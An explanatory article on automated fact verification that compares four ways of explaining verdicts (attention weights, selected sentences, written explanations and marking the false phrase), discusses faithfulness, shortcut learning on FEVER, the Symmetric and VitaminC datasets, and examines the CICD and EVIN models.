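# Explaining automated fact-checking verdicts: locating the false part of a claim, compared with attention weights, selected sentences and written explanations

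## Fact verification and what counts as explaining a verdict

Automated fact verification uses software to compare a statement (the claim) with a body of text (the evidence) and return a verdict, usually supported, refuted or not enough information. It is part of natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and it imitates part of the work of professional fact-checkers at organisations such as PolitiFact. In *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) divide the job into three stages: picking out claims worth checking, finding evidence, and verifying the claim against that evidence. They split the last stage into predicting a verdict and justifying it.

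A justification is harder to judge than a verdict. A dataset of correct answers can show whether a verdict is right, but even a justification that is entirely true may have nothing to do with how the software reached its verdict. Journalists justify their verdicts because, as Guo and colleagues point out, just calling a claim false often fails to persuade anyone. Software has a further reason to justify its verdicts, because its users usually cannot see how it works.

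A verdict describes how the text of a claim relates to the text of the evidence. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because the systems often do not assess the evidence itself. If the evidence is wrong, a false claim can correctly be labelled "supported".

### The FEVER task

Much of the research on explaining verdicts uses FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues introduced in *FEVER* (2018). Annotators received one sentence at a time from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, taken from a June 2017 copy, and wrote short claims that each contained a single piece of information. They then altered the claims in six ways: paraphrasing, negating, swapping in a similar or a dissimilar entity or relation, and making the claim more general or more specific. Some of these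 changes altered the meaning, which introduced false claims into the dataset. Most annotators had trouble negating a claim without just adding "not", so the designers reworked the interface to discourage that.

In a second round, annotators who knew the page but not the original sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified their choice. Under the guideline, they had to ask whether those sentences alone gave strong reason to believe the claim or stronger reason to disbelieve it. About a sixth of the claims need more than one sentence. For instance, supporting the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States requires one sentence that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another, from a different page, that identifies that county as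 the most populous.

Evidence refutes a claim only if the two cannot both be true. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as not enough information when the evidence was a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. Many people would have chosen refuted. A sentence saying that Canada had denied her citizenship would have been enough for that label.

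A system for this task usually works in three steps, which *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) lists as document retrieval, sentence retrieval and claim verification. Document retrieval finds Wikipedia pages likely to be relevant to the claim. Sentence retrieval, also known as sentence selection, picks out the few relevant sentences on those pages, and claim verification compares them with the claim and returns a verdict. In the first system that Thorne and colleagues built, both retrieval steps used word overlap, giving rare words more weight than common ones. The first step kept five pages, and the second kept five sentences.

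The third step is a case of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis follows from it, contradicts the hypothesis if the negation follows, and is neutral if neither follows. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their annotators the example of two dogs running through a field. This premise entails that there are animals outdoors, contradicts the statement that the pets are sitting on a couch, and is neutral towards the statement that some puppies are running to catch a stick.

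If the evidence is treated as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, the three relations of entailment, contradiction and neutral correspond to the verdicts supported, refuted and not enough information. In fact verification, the system must also find the evidence. Bowman and colleagues note that a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both describe the same event. Fact verification has the same difficulty.

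Researchers score systems on FEVER by label accuracy and by FEVER score. Label accuracy is the share of claims that receive the correct verdict, whatever evidence the system returned. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), which describes a public competition, sets a stricter rule for the FEVER score. A supported or refuted claim counts only if the system gives the correct verdict and also returns at least one complete set of evidence, meaning a minimal group of sentences that settles the claim. If a system labels the Rodney King claim as supported but returns only the sentence about the riots, the claim counts toward its label accuracy but not its FEVER score. Claims whose correct label is "not enough information" need no evidence. The test set is divided equally among the three labels, so a system that always gives that answer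 scores one third on both measures.

The FEVER score rewards a system for returning the right sentences with the right verdict, but it doesn't measure whether the verdict came from those sentences. It also depends on how thorough the annotators were. Thorne and colleagues had experts search all of Wikipedia for evidence on a sample of claims, with no suggested time limit. The ordinary annotators had found about 72% of the evidence.

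### Four explanations of one verdict

*LOREN* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2022) introduces its verification system with the claim "Donald Trump won the 2020 election". FEVER's copy of Wikipedia predates that election, so the claim is an illustration and not part of the dataset. Suppose a search returns one sentence reporting that Joe Biden defeated the incumbent president, Donald Trump, another giving the electoral votes as 306 for Biden and 232 for Trump, and a third reporting that turnout was the highest by percentage since 1900. The verdict is "refuted". A system could explain it by showing what the model attended to, showing selected sentences, writing a justification, or marking the false part of the claim.

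Attention weights are part of a neural network, which is a long calculation with adjustable numbers. A training program runs the calculation on labelled examples and changes the numbers a little at a time until the outputs mostly match the labels. For text, the network first turns each word into a list of numbers, called its representation, and then repeatedly updates that list using the surrounding words. Attention is one way of doing the update. The network computes a score for how much each word should contribute to the word being updated, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the representations in those proportions. When it updates "won", for example, it might give a weight of 0.5 to "defeated", 0.3 to "Biden" and 0.2 to everything else combined. The weights follow from the numbers adjusted in training and are not chosen by hand. The same method works for whole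 sentences or documents.

The network already computes these weights, so a developer can display them as shading over the text. Jain and Wallace (2019) observe in *Attention is not Explanation* that researchers often present the weights as showing how important each piece of the input is. The table shows such a display alongside the other three. The displays are made up for illustration, except for the pairing of "won" with "lost", which comes from Chen and colleagues.

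| Kind of explanation | What a reader might see |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | All three sentences, with "defeated" and "Biden" shaded dark and "turnout" pale |
| Selected sentences | The sentence stating that Biden defeated Trump |
| Written explanation | "Joe Biden won the 2020 election by 306 electoral votes to 232, so the claim is false." |
| False part of the claim | "Donald Trump": supported. "won": refuted, evidence gives "lost". "the 2020 election": supported |

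Shading and selected sentences show which evidence matters, but the reader still has to work out how it bears on the claim. Guo and colleagues call displaying the retrieved evidence a rather weak baseline for justification, because a justification should also explain how the evidence led to the verdict and what assumptions were made. The effect of the evidence is obvious for the election claim, since a defeated candidate did not win. It is harder to work out for the Rodney King claim because neither sentence alone is enough to decide the verdict.

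Identifying which part of a claim is false is a separate problem. In the claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 election, the false part is "won", since Trump did stand. Chen and colleagues call such a phrase the culprit. FEVER's annotators labelled whole claims and did not mark culprits, so a system trained on FEVER has to learn to find them without labelled examples. A claim can also have more than one possible culprit. The election claim becomes true if "lost" replaces "won" or if "Joe Biden" replaces "Donald Trump".

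A reader who knows which phrase is false may still not know what the evidence supports instead. The reader can almost infer the correction if the false word is "won", but not if it is a number. In a 2020 presidential debate, Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had brought back nothing. Marking "700,000" and "nothing" as false would tell the reader little about the actual figures. The PolitiFact verdict that Guo and colleagues reproduce gives them as about 450,000 jobs before the pandemic for Trump, and 916,000 for Obama and Biden, counting from the recovery after the Great Recession.

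Human fact-checkers do not always say which part of a claim is false. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, compare two published examples. One, about using saltwater to remove insects from strawberries, separates what is true in the claim from what is false. The other, about contact tracing in British schools, gives an overall conclusion.

A written explanation can cover all three questions in one sentence, as the one in the table nearly does. That appeals to readers, and it is also why the next distinction matters most for written explanations.

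### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

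A model might answer "refuted" whenever a claim says that somebody won something, because most such claims in its training data happened to be false. This is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label without the reasoning the task is meant to require. Kotonya and Toni note that FEVER contains idiosyncrasies that models can exploit. Such a model would answer "refuted" to the claim that Trump won the election without using the evidence. A second program might then write that Biden won by 306 electoral votes to 232. That sentence is true, and most readers would accept it as the reason for the verdict, but it played no part in the verdict, because the model would have answered "refuted" even if the evidence had said that Trump won.

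Jacovi and Goldberg describe a general version of this case. A text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce convincing explanations, but nothing guarantees that they match the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, because the judge would be more likely to distrust an obviously bad one.

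Conversely, an explanation can be faithful but useless to its reader. A printout of every multiplication the network performed on the election claim would be perfectly faithful but unreadable. A faithful explanation of the shortcut model's verdict could be much shorter: the claim was refuted because it contains "won". That would be useful to a developer, but not to someone who wants to know who won the election. Researchers commonly assume that more faithfulness means less plausibility, and vice versa, although *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) reports evidence that a method could achieve both.

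An explanation can be faithful even when the verdict is wrong. Suppose a model labels the election claim "supported" because it found a line naming Trump as president before the election, and the explanation displays that line. The explanation faithfully shows why the model reached the wrong verdict, which lets a reader see the mistake.

Asking people to rate explanations cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that raters who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people make better decisions does not establish faithfulness either. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats such help as a third property, utility. Jacovi and Goldberg show how much utility and faithfulness can differ with an invented system that highlights random content words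 when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with these highlights because the odd-looking ones would make them doubt the answer, but none of the highlights would reflect the model's reasoning.

That leaves tests on the model itself, such as deleting the words an explanation highlights and checking whether the verdict changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass perfectly, because an explanation simplifies the calculation it describes and so loses some detail. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

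### Explanations after the verdict and verdicts from explanations

The order in which a system produces its verdict and explanation also affects what the explanation can be. In what Sun calls predict-then-explain, the system first draws a verdict y from p(y | x), the probability of each verdict given the claim and evidence x, and then draws an explanation z from p(z | x, y). The explanation cannot have influenced the verdict, because the verdict came first. If the first step had wrongly returned "supported" for the election claim, the second step would have received that verdict as input and might well have argued for it. An explanation produced afterwards can still be faithful, but its faithfulness needs separate proof.

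Explain-then-predict reverses the order. The system draws an explanation z from p(z | x) and then a verdict y from p(y | x, z). This order may be no safer, because the second step still takes x, the claim and the evidence, as input and can produce a verdict without using the explanation.

The verdict is certain to depend on the explanation only if the system computes it from the explanation alone. One way to do this is with an aggregation rule, a fixed rule that derives the claim's verdict from the verdicts on its phrases, for example by returning "refuted" if any phrase is refuted. If "won" is the only refuted phrase in the election claim, changing its label to "supported" must change the claim's verdict. But a neural network still produces the phrase verdicts, and it could have marked "won" as refuted through the same shortcut as before.

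Attention weights are hard to place in this scheme. Some researchers considered models with attention interpretable by design because the weights are part of the calculation that leads to the verdict. Later work cast doubt on this, and Jacovi and Goldberg use this case to argue that interpretability by design is only a claim until it is tested.

Chen and colleagues present deriving the verdict from the explanation as a step towards "being right for the right reasons", which means reaching a correct verdict from the facts that make it correct. For the election claim, a system would answer "refuted" because the evidence reports that Trump lost. A system that derives its verdict from a mistaken explanation does not meet this standard, even if the verdict is correct.

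## Correct verdicts reached without reading the evidence

A classifier can give most FEVER claims the correct verdict without seeing any evidence. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained one on the claims alone, starting from BERT, a neural network Google had already trained on a large amount of text, including Wikipedia. The claim-only model scored 61.7% on FEVER's development set, where always giving the same verdict scores 33.3%. NSMN, the leading system in the FEVER competition, scored 69.7% with the evidence.

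Evidence can help more than that eight-point gap suggests. A later paper, *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), repeats the comparison with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and reports 61.5% from the claim alone and 88.9% from the claim and evidence together. Without the "not enough information" claims, the figures are 79.1% and 92.2%.

### Words that give the verdict away

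A model that reads only the claim could reach the correct verdict because it knows the facts or because the claim's wording hints at its label. To find out which, Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained two versions of an older network, InferSent. The first scored 57.3% after starting with word representations learned from a large body of text, which carry some knowledge of the world. The second started with random numbers, so it had no such knowledge, and still scored 54.1%. Most of the success therefore came from patterns in FEVER's own claims.

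To find the patterns, the researchers ranked pairs of words by a measure called local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here p(w, l) is how often the word pair w occurs in claims with the label l, p(l | w) is the share of w's occurrences that have that label, and p(l) is the label's overall share. The logarithm is large when the label is much more likely given the pair than it is overall. Multiplying by p(w, l) keeps rare pairs from ranking highest.

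The top word pair for "refuted" was "did not". In the training set, 83% of its occurrences were in refuted claims, although only about a fifth of all training claims are refuted. For "yet to", "failed to" and "refused to", the share was between 87% and 90%. All four associations were stronger in the development set. They arose because annotators made many of the false claims by negating a true sentence.

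### The Symmetric test set

Schuster, Shah and colleagues then built a test set in which the wording of a claim gives nothing away. They took 239 pairs of claim and evidence from FEVER. For each pair they wrote a new claim and new evidence that stand in the same relation to each other but state a contrary fact. One original claim is that Tim Roth is an English actor, and its evidence describes him as an English actor and director. The new pair has "American" in both places. Crossing the old and new sentences gives four pairs:

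| | Evidence: "English actor and director" | Evidence: "American actor and director" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor | supported | refuted |
| Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor | refuted | supported |

Each claim appears once with each label, and so does each piece of evidence, so a model that uses only the claim or only the evidence can do no better than chance. The full Symmetric test set has 956 claim-evidence pairs. To check the labels, two people labelled 285 of the pairs themselves and agreed with the intended labels in 94% of cases.

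Models trained on FEVER did badly on the new pairs even though they had the evidence. NSMN fell from 81.8% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims to 58.7%, BERT from 86.2% to 58.3%, and an older network called ESIM from 80.8% to 55.9%.

Give-away words may not explain the whole fall. Some of the new evidence contradicts well-known facts (in one pair, Aristotle never visits Athens), and a model could go wrong by relying on what it had already learned. That is also a failure to follow the evidence, and it matters outside test sets because facts change. Schuster, Shah and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won Wimbledon in July 2019. A system that checks her Wikipedia page should have changed its verdict when the page changed.

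### Small edits that reverse the verdict

*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduced VitaminC, a dataset built around such changes. Annotators examined 304,671 sentences that Wikipedia's editors had revised and found that 107,056 of the revisions changed a fact. Where possible, they wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and a second claim for which the reverse holds. For example, editors raised the sales figure for the Toyota Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, which reversed the verdict on a claim that sales were below five million. VitaminC also includes pairs made by rewriting FEVER's evidence, for a total of about 489,000 claim-evidence pairs.

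The researchers trained ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT, on FEVER and then changed the evidence so that the correct verdicts changed too. The model changed its verdict on only 56% of the claims. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%. Accuracy on FEVER fell from 95.1% to 94.2%, so a comparison on FEVER alone would favor the model that responds less to changes in the evidence.

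How much a model's accuracy drops also depends on the model and the details of its training. ALBERT, trained on FEVER alone, scored 81% on the Symmetric set, compared with 58% for BERT two years earlier.

### How recent systems fare

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on four newer datasets, leaving out FEVER because of its size. One of them, ClimateCheck, matches social-media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts. The researchers trained Longformer, a neural network, on the claims alone, and it scored 61.8% on ClimateCheck. AIC CTU and Sanctuary, the winner and runner-up of a 2025 fact-checking competition, retrieved evidence and scored 39.7% and 37.0%.

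This comparison favors Longformer, which was trained on ClimateCheck, while the other two systems came from a competition that used different data. A fairer test gives one model the same prompt with and without retrieved evidence. Retrieved evidence lowered the accuracy of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B by 19 points on ClimateCheck but raised it by 7 points on AVeriTeC, a dataset of claims taken from fact-checking websites.

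Usmanova and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It got 51 right (81.0%) from the claim alone, 24 (38.1%) with retrieved evidence and 55 (87.3%) with evidence that human annotators had chosen. On 55 ClimateCheck claims, it got one more right with the annotators' evidence than from the claim alone.

The 81% probably comes from facts the model had learned in training, or from published fact-checks of the same claims in its training data. Give-away wording is an unlikely source, because the researchers had not trained the model on AVeriTeC's labels. A correct verdict from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it used the text it was given. The text clearly did affect its verdicts, though, since poor evidence more than halved its score. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main obstacle. Some of the lost points may reflect sensible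 answers. If the retrieved passages are irrelevant, "not enough information" is the right answer, but it counts as an error when the dataset's label is "refuted".

The problem also occurs in Chinese. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), describes researchers who used the language model GPT-4 to write Symmetric-style pairs for a Chinese dataset. A strong Chinese model scored 86.7% on the original dataset but 57.8% on the new pairs. The survey covers 53 kinds of attack on fact-checking systems and finds defences against only 13. Not all 53 exploit shortcuts. Several plant fabricated evidence, which would mislead even a system that followed its evidence perfectly.

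### The argument for right reasons

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) define a model as accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and as right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem.

In one experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits in images with a grey patch in one corner. In the training images the shade of the patch encoded the digit, and in the test images it was random. The network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images, compared with 96% on a test without patches. The researchers prevented this by marking the patches as irrelevant and penalising the network during training for being sensitive to them.

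McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for similar behaviour in natural language inference. They suspected that models treat a premise as entailing any hypothesis built from its words. This rule fails in some cases. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". But in MNLI, a standard training set, 2,158 examples fit the rule and only 261 contradict it. They generated 30,000 test examples, half of which break this rule or a narrower version of it. On that half, four models that did well on MNLI, including BERT, mostly scored below 10%, where guessing would score 50%.

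These findings supply the first two premises of an argument for systems such as LOREN, whose designers call it a step towards being right for the right reasons:

1. A system can reach high accuracy through shortcuts.
2. Shortcuts fail when the data change.
3. A verdict derived from a correct explanation does not rest on a shortcut.

If all three are true, a system that derives its verdicts from correct explanations should remain just as accurate when the data changes so that the shortcuts no longer work.

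Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue that a score like a claim-only model's shows only that a model could do without the rest of its input, not that a model given the full input ignores it. They took natural language inference examples that simple models had solved, many of them from one sentence alone, and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Across the 600 edited examples, RoBERTa gave the new label more than 70% of the time in every category except neutral examples turned into entailments, where it did so 42% of the time. A reply, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), covers more tasks and finds that some models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

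The Symmetric results answer the objection for FEVER, because the models that failed on that test set had the evidence in their input. But the 56% from VitaminC means that a model trained on FEVER followed the changed evidence slightly more than half the time, so one model can use both the evidence and a shortcut.

The second premise is true only of changes that break the shortcut the model uses. The phrase "did not" would still predict "refuted" in any new dataset whose annotators wrote false claims by negating true ones. A model can therefore do well on new data and still depend on the shortcut.

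### Whether an explanation rules out a shortcut

The third premise is the most doubtful. It holds only if the explanation is correct and the verdict actually comes from it, and training a model to explain itself guarantees neither. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained language models to answer first and then explain, so the answers did not come from the explanations. Learning to explain often made the models less reliant on shortcuts when training examples were few, but tended to make them more reliant when there were more examples.

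In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested a design in which one network selects sentences from the evidence and a second predicts the verdict from those sentences alone. The researchers then inserted misleading sentences into FEVER's evidence. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried". A model that used all the text lost 12.8 points of accuracy, falling from 90.7% to 77.9%. The best model with a selection step lost 5.2 points, falling from 87.8% to 82.6%.

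This supports the third premise, but the details weaken that support. When the misleading sentence came first, the selector picked it in 56% of cases. In 22% of cases it picked that sentence and missed the correct evidence, yet 74% of the verdicts in those cases were still right. This is probably because the second network must see the claim to judge it, and RoBERTa reached 79% on two labels from claims alone. Those verdicts depended on the explanation in that the network saw no other evidence, but many were right even though the explanation was wrong.

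Training the selector on sentences that people had chosen made its selections agree better with human choices, but the selector also picked the misleading sentence more often, and the loss of accuracy grew from 5.2 to 8.8 points.

The same problem can occur when a network checks a claim phrase by phrase. Suppose the claim is that Trump defeated Biden and the evidence is that Biden defeated Trump. Every word of the claim is in the evidence. A network that relies on word overlap, as McCoy and colleagues describe, could mark "Trump", "defeated" and "Biden" as supported, and an aggregation rule would then return "supported" for the whole claim. The verdict would follow from the explanation, but both would be wrong. The same network would give correct verdicts for the phrases and the claim whenever the words were in the right order.

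Whether the third premise is true therefore depends on what "correct explanation" means. If a correct explanation only has to be true, the premise is false, because a system can produce a true explanation by using a shortcut. If the system must also have worked the explanation out properly from the evidence, the premise is true almost by definition. But it is then hard to show that a given system does this, and the form of its explanations is not enough to show it.

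### Robust accuracy without explanations

One can accept the first two premises and still see no need for explanations. On this view, verdicts only need to stay accurate when the data change, and researchers can train models for that directly. The best example is VitaminC, whose training pairs include the same claim with different labels, so a model cannot learn the label from the claim's wording. After training on VitaminC and FEVER, the larger version of ALBERT reached 94.8% on the Symmetric set without producing any explanations.

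Other methods keep FEVER's training data but change how much each example counts. Schuster, Shah and colleagues gave more weight to claims in which a give-away phrase appears with an unexpected label. In the reweighted data, the share of "did not" that falls in refuted claims dropped from 83% to 35%. BERT gained 3.3 points on the Symmetric pairs and lost 1.6 on FEVER. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) describes a stronger method, which gained 9.8 points on the Symmetric set. It also trains a claim-only model, and the main model learns less from examples that the claim-only model gets right. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists the resulting accuracy as 66%. Adding VitaminC to the training data produced similar gains, 10.4 points for the smaller ALBERT and 7.7 for the larger, but those models started from a much higher accuracy.

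A more philosophical argument for this view is that if a system changes its verdict whenever, and only when, the relevant fact in the evidence changes, it is hard to say what else "using the evidence" could mean. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez themselves included good generalisation in their definition of right reasons.

No existing test covers every relevant change, though, and robust accuracy is an average. If a model responds correctly to 86% of edits, a reader cannot tell from that figure whether a particular verdict is among the 14% of failures. A faithful explanation would help, but robust training does not automatically produce one. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) reports attacks that change which text a model selects as its explanation without changing the prediction, and finds that training for robust predictions did little to prevent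 them. On present evidence, the need to check individual verdicts is a better reason to want explanations than the hope that they will improve accuracy.

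## Attention weights as explanations in the CICD model

Attention weights are the easiest explanation to give a reader who wants to check an individual verdict, because the network has already computed them. *Unified Dual-view Cognitive Model for Interpretable Claim Verification* (Wu, Rao and colleagues, 2021) presents a system built around these weights. The system, CICD (short for collective and individual cognition), compares a claim with what other people have written about it in web articles or social media replies.

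Some of those people are wrong. Wu and colleagues give the example of a post claiming that dengue fever, which mosquitoes carry, can also spread through the air. One person replies that it must be true because they fell ill soon after their husband did. Another objects that not all mosquitoes carry dengue, which is irrelevant. A third calls the claim false and asks people to stop spreading it. A system that compares the claim with each reply separately could use any of these replies as evidence.

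### The attention formula

The standard formula for attention is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Each row of Q is a query, a list of numbers for a word that the network is updating. Each word that might contribute to the update has a key, which is a row of K, and a value, which is a row of V. QKᵀ multiplies each query by each key, number by number, and adds up the products. A larger result means a closer match. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query or key, keeps long lists from producing very large results. Softmax turns the results into attention weights by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total for that query. The network then uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values.

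Suppose a network is checking the claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 election. It is updating the word "won", whose query is (2, 1, 0, 1). The evidence has three words, and d is 4.

| Evidence word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| defeated | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| Biden | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| turnout | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

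The result is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or (0.76, 0.33). CICD's versions of attention leave out the division by √d, and some put a table of learned numbers between the query and the key, but they otherwise compute the weights in the same way.

### Two views of the replies

CICD's collective view takes in all the replies at once. Each word in the replies first gathers information from the claim through attention, which is meant to filter out advertisements and other irrelevant text. A decoder, a network that writes one word at a time, then produces a short passage that Wu and colleagues call global evidence. Before writing each word, it computes a score α for every word in the replies and a score β for every reply, and combines them:

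γᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼβᵢ / Σ αᵢⱼβᵢ

Here γᵢⱼ is the final weight of word j in reply i. A word gets a large weight only if both the word and its reply have high scores. For the dengue claim, the decoder generated "It is refuted that it spreads in the air". Without the reply scores, it drew on mistaken replies and generated "it maybe true that dengue fever could be transmitted through mosquitoes and air".

The individual view selects the k replies that differ most from the rest, pairs each with the claim, and runs attention in both directions. Attention from the claim to the reply picks out a fragment of evidence. Attention from the reply to the claim is meant to find the part of the claim that may be false, which is the closest CICD comes to looking for a specific false phrase.

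Training pulls the two views together. The program adjusts the network to reduce a quantity called the loss, which in CICD has two parts:

L = L_verdict + 0.2 × Σ Gₖ log(Gₖ / Iₖ)

L_verdict is large when the network gives a low probability to the correct verdict. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the collective view (G) and the individual view (I). It measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. If G were (0.7, 0.3) and I were (0.5, 0.5), the divergence would be about 0.08 and would add 0.016 to the loss.

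The aim is to weaken evidence that reflects one person's bias. But both views can agree on a falsehood if most of the replies repeat it.

Neither part of the loss compares the generated passage with a correct explanation, so training does not directly penalize a false or unreadable passage. Wu and colleagues do not explain how a decoder trained this way learns to write sentences.

### What CICD shows and how well it performs

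Wu and colleagues illustrate CICD's output with a claim that 120 million people had died of COVID-19, which came from a video of Joe Biden misspeaking. The individual view kept three of five replies and selected a fragment from each: "this video screenshot shows", "serious error" and a remark that the screenshot was one-sided. The first fragment is misleading because it seems to support the claim. The collective view generated the text "120 million Americans died of coronavirus is a serious error, Biden's mistake" and also mentioned the one-sided screenshot. CICD's final explanation highlights the words in the replies on which both views agree, so it leaves out the misleading fragment.

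A reader of the generated passage would learn that the number is wrong, but not what the right number is. One of the replies gives the right number, 120,000, and mentions that Biden had corrected himself at once.

This example and the dengue one are the only evidence that the explanations are good. Wu and colleagues did not ask people to rate them or test whether the verdict depends on the highlighted words. They evaluated only the verdicts. On claims from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact, CICD reached micro-averaged F1 scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.846 and 0.572, compared with 0.831 and 0.554 for the best earlier system in the comparison. Removing the part of the loss that pulls the views together lowered the scores to 0.831 and 0.556, and removing the collective view lowered them to 0.791 and 0.526.

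On FEVER, CICD gave the correct verdict for 76.3% of the development claims and 73.1% of the test claims. KGAT, a system that passes information between pieces of evidence along a graph, scored 74.5% and 71.6%. CICD beat the claim-only BERT model by about 15 points on the development set. Wu and colleagues do not report a FEVER score, so the results do not show how often CICD had the right sentences when it gave the right verdict. FEVER is also an odd test for a system designed to balance people's opinions, because the evidence in FEVER consists of encyclopedia sentences.

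The design allows CICD to use the same shortcuts as a claim-only model. CICD computes its verdict from the outputs of both views, so the generated passage is part of the calculation. But the individual view takes the claim's own representation, adds information from a reply, and passes the result to the final step. The network can therefore pick up wording in the claim that gives away the verdict, whatever the highlighted evidence contains.

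### Finding a conflict and finding the error

EVIN, a related model from the same group, starts from a problem with using disagreement as an explanation. Wu, Rao and colleagues, in *Evidence Inference Networks for Interpretable Claim Verification* (2021), give the example of a tip for disinfecting a face mask by heating it in a microwave for three minutes. Of the four replies, one person just plans to try it. The other three object:

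- Overheating destroys the mask's internal structure, so it no longer protects the wearer.
- Heat may kill the virus, but the mask could catch fire.
- A microwave that has heated a mask may not be clean enough for food.

All three conflict with the tip, but according to Wu and colleagues, only the first questions the false part, that one can "just heat" the mask. A system that highlights the worry about food has found a real disagreement but has not explained why the claim is false.

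Even in this example, it is not clear which part of the tip is false. The first objection disputes the tip's implication that the mask is still usable afterwards, not its statement that the microwave disinfects the mask. The fire risk could count against the tip for the same reason. Someone has to decide what a claim asserts before deciding which part is false, and the datasets that EVIN learns from label only whole claims.

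Instead of making that decision, EVIN looks for what people discuss most. It uses attention between the claim and all the replies to pick out the claim's "core" segments and the replies' overall opinion. A second layer compares that opinion with each reply to find conflicts, and a third gives more weight to conflicts that match the core segments. For a false claim that the comedian Bill Murray was running for president, the second layer picked out a remark from someone willing to vote for him, and the third picked out "a complete hoax" and the statement that he was not running. Removing the third layer lowered the F1 score on Snopes from 0.842 to 0.801, so the matching helps the verdicts. But it depends on people having discussed the false part, and the score was only 0.751 on Snopes claims with fewer than three articles.

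EVIN's examples also suggest that a model could do well on this dataset by finding other people's verdicts in the evidence. The words that EVIN selects most often include "rumor" for false claims and "confirmed" for true ones. In one example, an article says that Snopes, the source of the dataset's labels, confirmed a true claim about a remark by President Bush. A phrase like "a complete hoax" is a fair reason to doubt a claim, but it does not show which part of the claim is false.

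### The dispute over attention as explanation

Highlighting words by their attention weights assumes that those words are responsible for the verdict. Jain and Wallace tested this assumption on sentiment classification, question answering and natural language inference. Like CICD, most of their networks used a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions and carries information from each word to the next.

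They first checked whether attention ranks words in the same order as two other measures of importance. One is how much the output changes when a word is removed. The other is the gradient, which shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in a word's representation. Kendall's τ compares two rankings, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. On SNLI, Bowman and colleagues' natural language inference dataset, the average τ was between 0.36 and 0.44. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the agreement with gradients was higher, at 0.53 to 0.59. This is probably because a BiLSTM's representation of "turnout" also contains information about the words around it, so a weight on that position applies partly to those words too.

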